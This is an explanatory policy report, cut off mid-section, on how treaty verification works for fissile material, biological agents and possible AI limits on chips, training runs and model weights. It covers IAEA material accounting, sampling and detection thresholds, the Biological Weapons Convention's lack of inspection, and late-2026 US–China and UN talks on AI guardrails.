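# What must be verified: fissile material, dual-use biology, and AI compute or model weights

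## What verification is and who does it today

In arms control, verification means checking whether states keep to limits they have accepted. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organization within the United Nations system, carried out its first nuclear field inspection in 1962 and still inspects today. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 but never created an inspectorate for the ban. There are no international limits on artificial intelligence to check yet, although governments spent much of autumn 2026 discussing guardrails of some kind.

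Someone will have to check any agreed limits on bomb material, germs or AI. A single organization might struggle to check all three, because its inspectors would have to track things that have very little in common. Plutonium is a metal, and inspectors can weigh it. Bacteria multiply, so a recorded quantity is soon out of date. A trained AI model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

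### The steps of verification

Most verification systems follow the same steps. Governments agree on a rule and choose an object of verification, which is what inspectors will track to judge compliance. Each state then declares what it holds or does. Inspectors check whether this declaration is correct (what the state reported is true) and complete (the state left nothing out). An authority uses their findings to judge whether the state is complying, and if it is not, other states respond.

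Nuclear inspection is the most developed example of verification. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the IAEA's measures for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Such a state usually signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency, which covers all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities past the mining stage. The state reports its material and the design of its plants. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, check seals and cameras, and take environmental samples.

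The strongest finding the IAEA can make about a state, called the broader conclusion, is that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The agency reaches this conclusion when it reviews everything it knows and finds no indication to the contrary. The IAEA (2022) concedes in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, and it aims instead for credible assurance.

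The agency also cannot punish anyone. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), inspectors report to the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors, the board can refer the case to the UN Security Council, and the council can impose sanctions or authorize force. Iran went through this whole process. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there in 2002, IAEA inspectors confirmed violations, and the referral led to sanctions and eventually to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. IAEA reports showed Iran still complying at first, but Iran cut back its compliance as the sanctions tightened, and the deal broke down even though the inspectors had done their job.

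Checks can also stop while the rule remains in place. Under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia inspected each other directly, without an international body. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but without inspections neither could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

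### Diversion and undeclared activity

Checking that a declaration is correct requires different work from checking that it is complete. Diversion means removing a declared item from its permitted use, and inspectors look for it by comparing the declared list with what is there. For states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA's definition of diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that missing material went into a weapon.

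Undeclared activity is prohibited or reportable activity that the state has left out of its declaration. Inspectors have no list to work from, so they must consider the whole country and rely much more on indirect evidence and tips, as in Iran.

For decades the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites. That changed in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared places in some states with comprehensive agreements in force. In 1993 the agency began a program to strengthen its ability to check that states' declarations were complete. The program produced the 1997 model for an additional protocol, a second agreement under which a state supplies more information and grants more access. The agency drew its first broader conclusion in 1999, and it draws that conclusion only for states with both agreements in force.

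What counts as undeclared depends on what a state must declare. The comprehensive agreement does not apply safeguards to material still in mining or ore processing, but the additional protocol requires a state to report its uranium mines. Omitting a mine is therefore a violation only for a state bound by the protocol. An AI agreement would also have to specify what states must declare. If they had to report only data centers above a certain size, a smaller one would not count as undeclared, whatever its owners did inside it.

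The two tasks overlap when a state uses a declared plant to make something it does not report. The IAEA treats detecting this as a separate objective. The AI equivalent would be a declared data center that hosts an unreported project. A single violation can also combine declared material, unreported activity at a known plant, and an undisclosed site. For example, one route in the agency's planning starts with declared spent fuel, continues with unreported processing at a known plant, and ends at a site the state has never disclosed. That is somewhat reassuring, since inspectors need to catch the state at only one of these stages.

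### Why inspectors track a proxy

The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids bombs, but inspectors mostly track fissile material as a proxy. A finished bomb is compact, and a cheating government would keep it well away from visitors. Producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large plants, and every nuclear weapon needs one of them or a close equivalent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out.

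With AI the danger lies in what a model is capable of doing, and that is hard to establish from outside. In the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, the authors judge current techniques for reading a model's inner workings inadequate for proving anything reliable to another party. They turn to computing power instead, which the field calls "compute", and give these reasons:

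- It is necessary. Training the most advanced models takes enormous amounts of it, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
- It is detectable, because large-scale development needs big clusters of machines in physical buildings.
- It is excludable. Governments can withhold hardware in a way that they cannot withhold data or algorithms, which people copy easily.
- It is quantifiable, for example in operations per second.
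- It is concentrated. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

This is a good list, but it mixes two separate issues. Excludability and concentration matter more for how easily governments could control computing, and how few parties would have to agree, than for whether computing is a reliable proxy for dangerous capability.

A proxy used for verification has to pass four tests. It should be necessary for the danger, or a state with accurate accounts may still be dangerous. It should be measurable, so that inspectors can determine how far off a declaration is. It should be hard to hide, because otherwise inspectors can confirm only what a state reports. It should also be hard to replace, since a state with a substitute could respect the limit and still reach the forbidden result.

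The last test has no clear counterpart in the board's list, and it is probably where computing looks weakest. Nuclear inspectors have faced a mild form of the problem. In 1999 the IAEA's governors considered two possible substitutes for uranium and plutonium, the elements neptunium and americium. They judged the risk from neptunium considerably lower than that from uranium or plutonium, and the risk from americium practically nil at the time. The agency wrote to 39 states asking about stocks and exports, and set up voluntary monitoring. There were few substitutes, and the agency could keep track of them.

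Better algorithms can substitute for computing by producing the same ability with fewer operations, and inspectors cannot put a physical seal on an algorithm. The doubling every six months shows that leading developers have kept using more computing, but not that a particular dangerous ability will always need as much as it does now.

### Who verifies what now

The IAEA had 178 member states in 2024, but it does not inspect them all on the same terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it lists eligible facilities and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. The agency aims to detect any withdrawal of material from the chosen facilities, but not to search the country for undeclared activity.

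António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in November 2026 that two countries and a limited number of companies have the capacity to turn AI into a weapon, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The two countries are presumably the United States and China. Any serious AI limit would have to bind them first, but they are among the few states where the IAEA sees only what the government offers. This weakens the usual analogy between nuclear inspection and a future AI inspectorate.

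The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose founders modeled it on the IAEA, checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW carries out routine inspections, oversees the destruction of stockpiles and investigates alleged violations. A member that suspects another of a violation can also request a challenge inspection, which can begin within 12 hours of notification and which the suspected state may not refuse. Despite these powers, Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with inspections, and it lost some of its rights under the convention as a result.

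The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has nothing comparable, and no formal process for inspection. A small Implementation Support Unit helps run its meetings, and member states volunteer information about their activities. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program despite the convention, and the world learned of it from defectors. Even so, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), part of CBW Events' long-running series of reports on the convention's meetings, points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It is hard to tell how much it deserves, since armies may have had their own reasons to avoid biological weapons. Talks on strengthening the convention continue, and a working group is due to meet again on December 7, 2026.

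### AI diplomacy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits AI chips, the computation used to train a model, or the possession of a trained model, and no international body has the right to inspect any of them. But diplomacy has sped up, along two tracks.

One is between Washington and Beijing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held a dialogue on AI in September, while President Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. At a summit that month, he and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence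 without defining the term. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) notes that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Of the steps of verification, the agreement provides at most a rule. Nobody has named anything for inspectors to examine, and it is not obvious what they could examine when the promise concerns who makes a decision inside a military command.

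The other track runs through the United Nations. In September Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, he urged member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation would require common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

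The proposed framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. These measures are closer to product safety than to arms control. The published list does not limit computing or restrict who may hold a model, so it leaves open what an inspector would count. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will be responsible for meeting the one-year deadline.

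### Five objects to compare

Since no agreement has settled what an AI inspector would track, the comparison has to take in several candidates. Proposals for AI center on the hardware, the computation or the finished model. With the nuclear and biological cases, that makes five objects:

- Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs for its explosive chain reaction.
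- Biological agents and equipment are the microbes and toxins that could serve as weapons, together with the tools for growing and processing them, most of which are dual use, meaning that they have both permitted civilian uses and prohibited ones.
- AI chips are processors specialized for training or running AI models, and companies usually install them by the thousand in data centers.
- A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model, so it is an activity with a beginning and an end.
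- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored in a file that anyone with access can copy.

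## How fissile material is accounted for by weight

Inspectors check a nuclear plant much as auditors check a warehouse. They calculate how much uranium or plutonium the site should hold, measure how much it does hold, and investigate any difference. This method suits fissile material unusually well because the material is hard to make and easy to recognize.

### Why bomb material can be measured

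A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. Natural uranium will not explode because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element, with its own atomic weight) that splits readily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly does not split. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors typically contains around 4%, and the IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched at 20% or more. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their weight, which differs by about 1%, usually with long chains of centrifuges.

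Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. To obtain it, a state must reprocess the spent fuel, working behind thick shielding to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste.

Uranium and plutonium are radioactive, and each isotope gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector outside a sealed container can show which isotopes are inside and how enriched the uranium is. Plutonium atoms also split spontaneously, releasing several neutrons at once. Inspectors can count the neutrons that arrive together to estimate the mass of plutonium in a sealed container. Uranium emits far fewer neutrons, so they expose it to a neutron source and count the neutrons it emits in response. When they need more precision, they weigh the container and send a sample of the material to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf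 in Austria.

Accounting is also easier because the quantities change only in predictable ways. Plutonium decays, and reactors consume some isotopes and produce others, but operators can calculate these changes and enter them in the accounts.

### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The IAEA judges how large a loss matters by using a threshold called the significant quantity, which includes an allowance for the material that a state would lose in processing. The agency decides how often to inspect by estimating a conversion time for each form of material, which is the time a well-prepared state would need to turn it into finished metal parts for a weapon. It uses these estimates to set timeliness goals, its targets for how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

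The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. That edition defines detection time but doesn't set a number of months, so the goals in the last column come from an earlier edition, as quoted in Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). At least one of these goals is still in use. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that the agency reminded Iran in July 2025 that the goal for highly enriched uranium is one month.

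| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
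| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An advisory group of outside experts proposed the original detection goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, have argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. Cochran also finds it puzzling that the goal for detection is a month when conversion may take ten days. A month is also too short for diplomacy, since the inspectors, the Board of Governors and the Security Council would all have to act before the state finished the conversion.

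The objection about timing is hard to answer, because a monthly check may well find a diversion only after the state has used the material. The goal still has some deterrent value, since a government planning a diversion must expect discovery within weeks, probably before it has more than one or two weapons. However, this is a weaker assurance than preventing the state from building the first weapon.

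### Closing the balance

Accounting begins by dividing a site into material balance areas. An area may be a whole reactor or one section of a processing plant. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and take stock of what is inside.

The operator records every change, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. These entries produce a book inventory, the amount that ought to be present. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory by measuring what is actually there. The difference is the material unaccounted for, usually shortened to MUF:

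MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

"Receipts" and "shipments" here cover every recorded increase and decrease, including what a reactor produces and consumes. Suppose an area opens the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg. The books then show 350 kg. If the operator measures 347 kg, the MUF is 3 kg. A negative MUF would mean the operator had measured more than the books show.

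What those 3 kg mean depends on the plant. At most reactors and fuel stores, the material is in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, which nobody opens on site. The MUF should be exactly zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. Other plants handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. Their measurements are never perfect, so some MUF is normal, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error could account for it.

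Inspectors verify the operator's figures by comparing the plant's records with the state's reports, matching one site's shipments with another's receipts, checking the operator's instruments and taking their own measurements. Sometimes they visit several plants at about the same time, so that a state cannot move material between them and have it counted twice.

Seals and cameras keep measurements valid between inspectors' visits. A seal joins the moving parts of a container so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. Some seals are loops of wire with unique markings, while others monitor a fiber-optic cable electronically and log each opening. Together with cameras and radiation monitors, seals give inspectors an unbroken record of where an item has been, called continuity of knowledge, so they don't have to measure it again. If a seal is broken, inspectors must go back and measure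 to find out whether anything is missing.

### How many items inspectors must measure

Measuring every can in a large store would take too long, so inspectors measure a random sample. The sample size depends on how many cans would have to be missing or empty to make up a significant quantity.

Take a store of N equal items, d of which are false. Inspectors pick n items at random. The chance that any one false item escapes the sample is 1 − n/N, so the chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the chance of a miss that the inspectors are willing to accept. Setting (1 − n/N)^d equal to β and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA's glossary:

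n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

Suppose the store holds 500 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. The goal quantity is 8 kg, so d = 4. For a 95% chance of detection, β is 0.05, and its fourth root is about 0.473. Then n = 500 × (1 − 0.473), or 264 cans. The formula is approximate because inspectors never pick the same can twice, but the error is small. The exact chance of missing all four false cans in a sample of 264 is 4.9%.

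Inspectors would therefore have to measure more than half the store. The agency's common targets are less demanding. Detection probabilities of 20%, 50% and 90% would require measuring 28, 80 and 219 cans, respectively, in the same store.

The number of cans inspectors must measure depends heavily on how much each can holds. If each held 100 grams, a state would have to empty 80 of them to obtain 8 kg, and a sample of only 19 would give the same 95% assurance. The number also depends on the definition of a significant quantity. If Cochran is right that the threshold should be an eighth of its present value, a single missing 2 kg can (d = 1) would exceed it, and inspectors would have to measure 475 of the 500 cans.

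The formula assumes that a falsified item contains none of its declared material and that the instruments never err. In practice, someone might remove only part of the contents, and a quick radiation check could miss that. The agency therefore gives most items in its sample a fast test and a smaller number a precise one. Inspectors could apply the formula to any stock they can count, including AI chips.

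### Why large plants defeat the scales

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and moves the plutonium through tanks and pipes before turning it into powder, so there are no cans to count until the end of the line. Every measurement of volume or concentration is slightly off, and some plutonium sticks to the equipment, where the operator can only estimate it. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when different kinds of plant close their material balance: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for plutonium at a reprocessing plant, 4% for stored scrap and 25% for stored waste.

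A standard error of one percent is respectable for such a messy process, but at a large plant it amounts to a lot of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to take in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This is only the typical size of a measurement error without any diversion, and some errors would be larger.

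The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of years with no loss, and measurement errors follow a bell curve, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg. To trigger that alarm 95% of the time, a real loss has to exceed it by another 1.645 standard errors. The total is about 3.3 standard errors, which is 264 kg of plutonium, or 33 significant quantities. A false alarm rate of 1%, which the glossary gives as an example, would raise the total to nearly 320 kg.

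The same test is almost useless for detecting a loss of 8 kg, which would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5% to about 6%. At 1% uncertainty, an annual balance can reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity only at plants that handle less than about 240 kg of plutonium a year.

Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, put the threshold for an 800-tonne plant at 246 kg, probably because they assume slightly less plutonium in the fuel. They add that the IAEA could not meet its original detection goal at such plants and adopted a looser one based on what instruments could achieve. Newer equipment may improve on the agency's uncertainty figures, which date from the 1970s, but a former head of the IAEA's Rokkasho project acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7% or 0.8% would leave the plant far from the goal. At 0.7%,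 the threshold is still about 184 kg.

Closing the balance more often would help detect a sudden diversion, because less plutonium passes through the plant between checks. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so frequent balances have to rely on estimates of what is in the pipes. One system used for these estimates at Rokkasho has an uncertainty of 6%. Frequent checks help less with a slow diversion, because a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every time, so its errors don't cancel out over many measurements as random errors tend to.

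### What happened at real plants

Kuperman and colleagues collected a number of published discrepancies, all larger than one significant quantity:

- At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg by 1994. Most of it was apparently dust inside the sealed boxes where technicians handled the material. The operator spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and in 1996 announced that it had reduced the figure to less than 10 kg.
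- Tokai's older reprocessing plant had received 206 kg more plutonium on paper than it had measured, as Japan admitted in 2003. Officials later attributed all but 59 kg to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay.
- At Cadarache in France, the operator of a closed fuel plant expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium left in the equipment. By 2009 the cleanup had recovered 22 kg, and officials thought the total might reach 39 kg.
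- At Sellafield in England, a 2005 audit of a fuel plant found 29.6 kg unaccounted for. In the same year the operator discovered that a pipe at the neighboring reprocessing plant had been leaking for months into the building. The spilled liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium.

None of these cases involved a proven diversion. The British and French plants also belonged to countries that already had nuclear weapons, so we can learn about the accounting method from them but very little about cheating. At Sellafield, the method worked in that the operator's accountants noticed the missing plutonium before any safety detector did. But they noticed it about eight months after the leak began, and the detection goal for separated plutonium is one month.

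The paper cites a gap of 19.8 kg at an Iranian laboratory in 2011 as evidence that suspected diversion there was more than hypothetical. The example is weak because the inspectors were checking natural uranium and process waste, and 19.8 kg of natural uranium is about 0.2% of a significant quantity.

The IAEA replies to its critics that weighing was never meant to be the only safeguard. Its glossary describes accounting as a measure of fundamental importance, with containment and surveillance as complementary measures. Cameras can record spent fuel arriving, seals can protect tanks of plutonium solution, and inspectors can visit at short notice. Anyone removing 8 kg over a year would have to get it past all of these, even if the accounts never showed the loss.

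Kuperman and colleagues accept that such measures are useful but do not regard them as a substitute. A reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for cameras and seals to cover. Another difficulty is that when a seal or camera shows something odd, inspectors settle the matter by measuring the material, according to the glossary, and at a large bulk plant that measurement is not good enough.

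On balance, the critics seem right about large reprocessing plants. Inspectors there rely mainly on watching the exits, and it is much harder to estimate the probability that this would detect a diversion than to do so for a random sample of cans. The problem is confined to a few places, because item counting works well at the reactors and stores that make up most of the sites inspectors visit. Only five commercial reprocessing plants were operating in 2012, but such plants produce tonnes of separated plutonium.

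### Material outside the accounts

A perfect material balance doesn't show whether a state has facilities that inspectors don't know about. In Iraq, for example, inspectors regularly checked the material declared under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors working alongside a UN commission uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, much of it at undeclared sites.

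The additional protocol of 1997 was the main legal response. A state that accepts it must also describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, every building on its nuclear sites, its factories for certain nuclear equipment and its exports of such equipment. A secret program needs people, machines and supplies, and a wider declaration gives the agency more chances to find inconsistencies.

Inspectors can then ask for complementary access to check particular places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They may look around, examine records, use radiation detectors and wipe surfaces with clean cloths. These swipes are powerful evidence because nuclear work sheds microscopic particles, and a laboratory can determine the isotopes in a single one. Cochran's paper quotes the physicist Marvin Miller's view that swipes had dramatically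 improved the agency's ability to catch a declared plant secretly making highly enriched uranium.

The protocol has limits, and a state can decline to sign it. In states that do sign, the agency may not check the extra information they provide "mechanistically or systematically", so it needs a reason for many of its visits. It cannot take environmental samples across a whole region until the Board of Governors has approved the method. The protocol also doesn't make a hidden centrifuge plant much easier to find from a distance, because such a plant can be small, uses little electricity and releases very little into the air.

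### How much the system covers

Safeguards agreements were in force with 191 states in June 2025, according to the IAEA, but the assurance they provide varies considerably. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol, according to a summary of the IAEA's results by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. A further 45 states had no protocol in force. The IAEA drew some conclusion for 175 of the 190 states where it worked that year, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The other 15 had outdated agreements, meant for countries with little or no nuclear material, that give inspectors too little information to draw a conclusion.

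The largest gap in safeguards is in the states that already have nuclear weapons. In the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, the agency applied safeguards at only 10 selected facilities in 2024. Their military stocks, which include most of the world's highly enriched uranium, are not inspected. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors there see only the items each government has agreed to submit. Even a treaty member without nuclear weapons may withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel, after making an arrangement with the agency.

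The IAEA's inspectorate is small for the amount of work it does. The agency reported carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024 at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of a little over two per location. It also reported that the amount of material under safeguards was still growing.

The standard agreement caps routine inspection at a reactor at 50 person-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium, the cap is 30 times the square root of the kilograms it holds or processes, whichever is larger, but the cap is never below 450 person-days. A plant with 8 tonnes could receive up to about 2,700 person-days, or nine inspectors working full time. If a plant doubles in size, its measurement error in kilograms also doubles, but because of the square root, the maximum inspection time rises by only about 40%.

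### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors lost access to material they had already measured. The IAEA estimates that the country held 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on June 13, 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. That total included 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kg would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

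The agency halted its inspections when the attacks began. The United States bombed three sites on June 22, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its staff. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming work. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to several undamaged facilities, but not to any of the seven damaged ones that had held declared material. The agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over the uranium at those seven sites.

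A new war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA said in a September 1 report that it could not establish the current size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The 440.9 kg figure that news reports still use therefore describes the stockpile on a single day in June 2025.

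Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's declared enrichment plants. States are supposed to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it, but Iran stopped applying that rule in 2021. On June 12, 2025, it notified the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go there the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

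Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat of attack, but that it will resume its obligations when conditions allow (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on November 19. By then, the highly enriched uranium had gone 17 months without a check.

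Uranium decays very slowly, so inspectors could in principle resume the accounting by measuring whatever Iran shows them. But the strikes may have buried or scattered some of it. If the measured total is less than 440.9 kg, inspectors may be unable to tell how much of the missing uranium is under the rubble and how much Iran has moved.

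## Why biological agents and equipment cannot be accounted for by quantity

Inspectors of a biological weapons ban could not rely on an old measurement of an agent, because a few living cells can become a large stock within days. Uranium does not multiply, so the 440.9 kg of enriched uranium that inspectors recorded in Iran in June 2025 is still a fair guide to how much they need to find, unless Iran has enriched more since.

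### Why the balance fails

A material balance works for uranium and plutonium because their quantities change only in ways an operator can calculate. Living things, however, multiply whenever they have warmth and food.

Take the harmless strain of *E. coli* that students grow in teaching laboratories. In a good broth it divides at least every half hour or so. If a flask starts with N₀ cells and the doubling time is T, the number after a time t is:

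N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

A culture that doubles every half hour grows by a factor of 2^20, slightly more than a million, in ten hours. Growth stops when the food runs out or waste builds up, but anyone can restart it by putting a drop of the culture into fresh broth.

Suppose a factory declares 1,000 liters of this culture and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty that the IAEA expects for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. Their measurement could be off by 10 liters. Someone who removes one milliliter has taken one ten-thousandth of that error, and after 20 doublings in a suitable vessel will have as many cells as the whole factory. Better instruments would hardly help here, because one living cell is in principle enough to grow a new culture, whereas at Rokkasho they would at least narrow the gap between the measurement error and the amount that matters.

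Because biological agents grow, a government that expects inspectors could also destroy all but a small frozen sample of its stock and regrow the rest after they leave. Inspectors who find an empty tank therefore learn little about what it will hold next month. A state that gives up its plutonium, by contrast, needs a reactor, a reprocessing plant and usually years to replace it.

Toxins, the poisons that living things produce, are a partial exception. They are chemicals and do not multiply, so inspectors can weigh them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists two, ricin and saxitoxin, and limits how much a state may hold. But the plant or microbe that makes a toxin can reproduce, so a state that has surrendered its toxin can make more.

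In *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (UN Institute for Disarmament Research, 2019), Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, concludes that biology cannot be verified by material accountancy. The British government described verification that year as more a matter of "transparency, insight and candour" than of counting objects such as fermenters. In 1968, when Britain was first proposing a treaty, one of its ministers had already said that a fully effective system of verification was "beyond the wit of man".

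### Agents from nature and from data

Particles of highly enriched uranium are strong evidence because they do not occur in nature, but many biological agents do. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in much of the world and infect livestock, so finding them near a laboratory does not necessarily mean anything is wrong. A state also could not prove that it had given up such an agent by destroying its cultures, since it could collect more.

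Accusations are also hard to settle because biological agents occur naturally. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that had ravaged the potato crop in Matanzas province. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal consultative meeting. According to UNIDIR, both countries and many other delegations were satisfied with how the meeting was conducted, but it did not resolve the accusation. The insects would have looked much the same whether an aircraft had released them or they had spread naturally.

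Smallpox comes closest to being an agent that inspectors could track. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are supposed to keep the virus. But in 2014, workers clearing a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health found vials of it that had been there, unrecorded, for decades.

For some agents, a state may not need a physical sample. Laboratories can now make tailored strands of DNA from digital data or order them from a company, as Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022) explain in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*. Researchers showed in 2002 that they could assemble poliovirus from its published sequence. Where this is possible, inspectors face a problem much like that of a copied AI model, because destroying the physical stock does not destroy the information.

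Revill and colleagues think that a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties probably still requires specialist knowledge, time and considerable resources. Inspectors can look for evidence of these, even though the organism itself is a poor thing to base verification on.

### Equipment with ordinary uses

Counting equipment works less well for biology than for uranium enrichment, where inspectors count centrifuges, because biological equipment has civilian uses in many fields. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs an enrichment plant, but many companies use fermenters, which are tanks with controlled temperature and air supply, to make vaccines, insulin, food ingredients and detergent enzymes. Hospitals and veterinary institutes need sealed rooms with filtered air to diagnose dangerous infections safely.

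There are also many more possible sites than for nuclear material. *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance* (Revill, 2024) reports that some 17,000 institutions published on biology in 2022. The IAEA does field work at about 1,300 locations. Most of the 17,000 could not make a weapon, so the comparison exaggerates the task, but someone would still have to identify those that could.

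A 2021 survey by Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz found only 59 laboratories with the highest level of containment that were operating, under construction or planned. Many of them are smaller than 200 square meters, and a government willing to endanger its own workers could do without one. Factories are also becoming harder to characterize because some now grow cultures in disposable containers, which lets a site switch products quickly. Inspectors therefore can't assume that a plant they saw last year still makes the same product.

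### A ban on purposes

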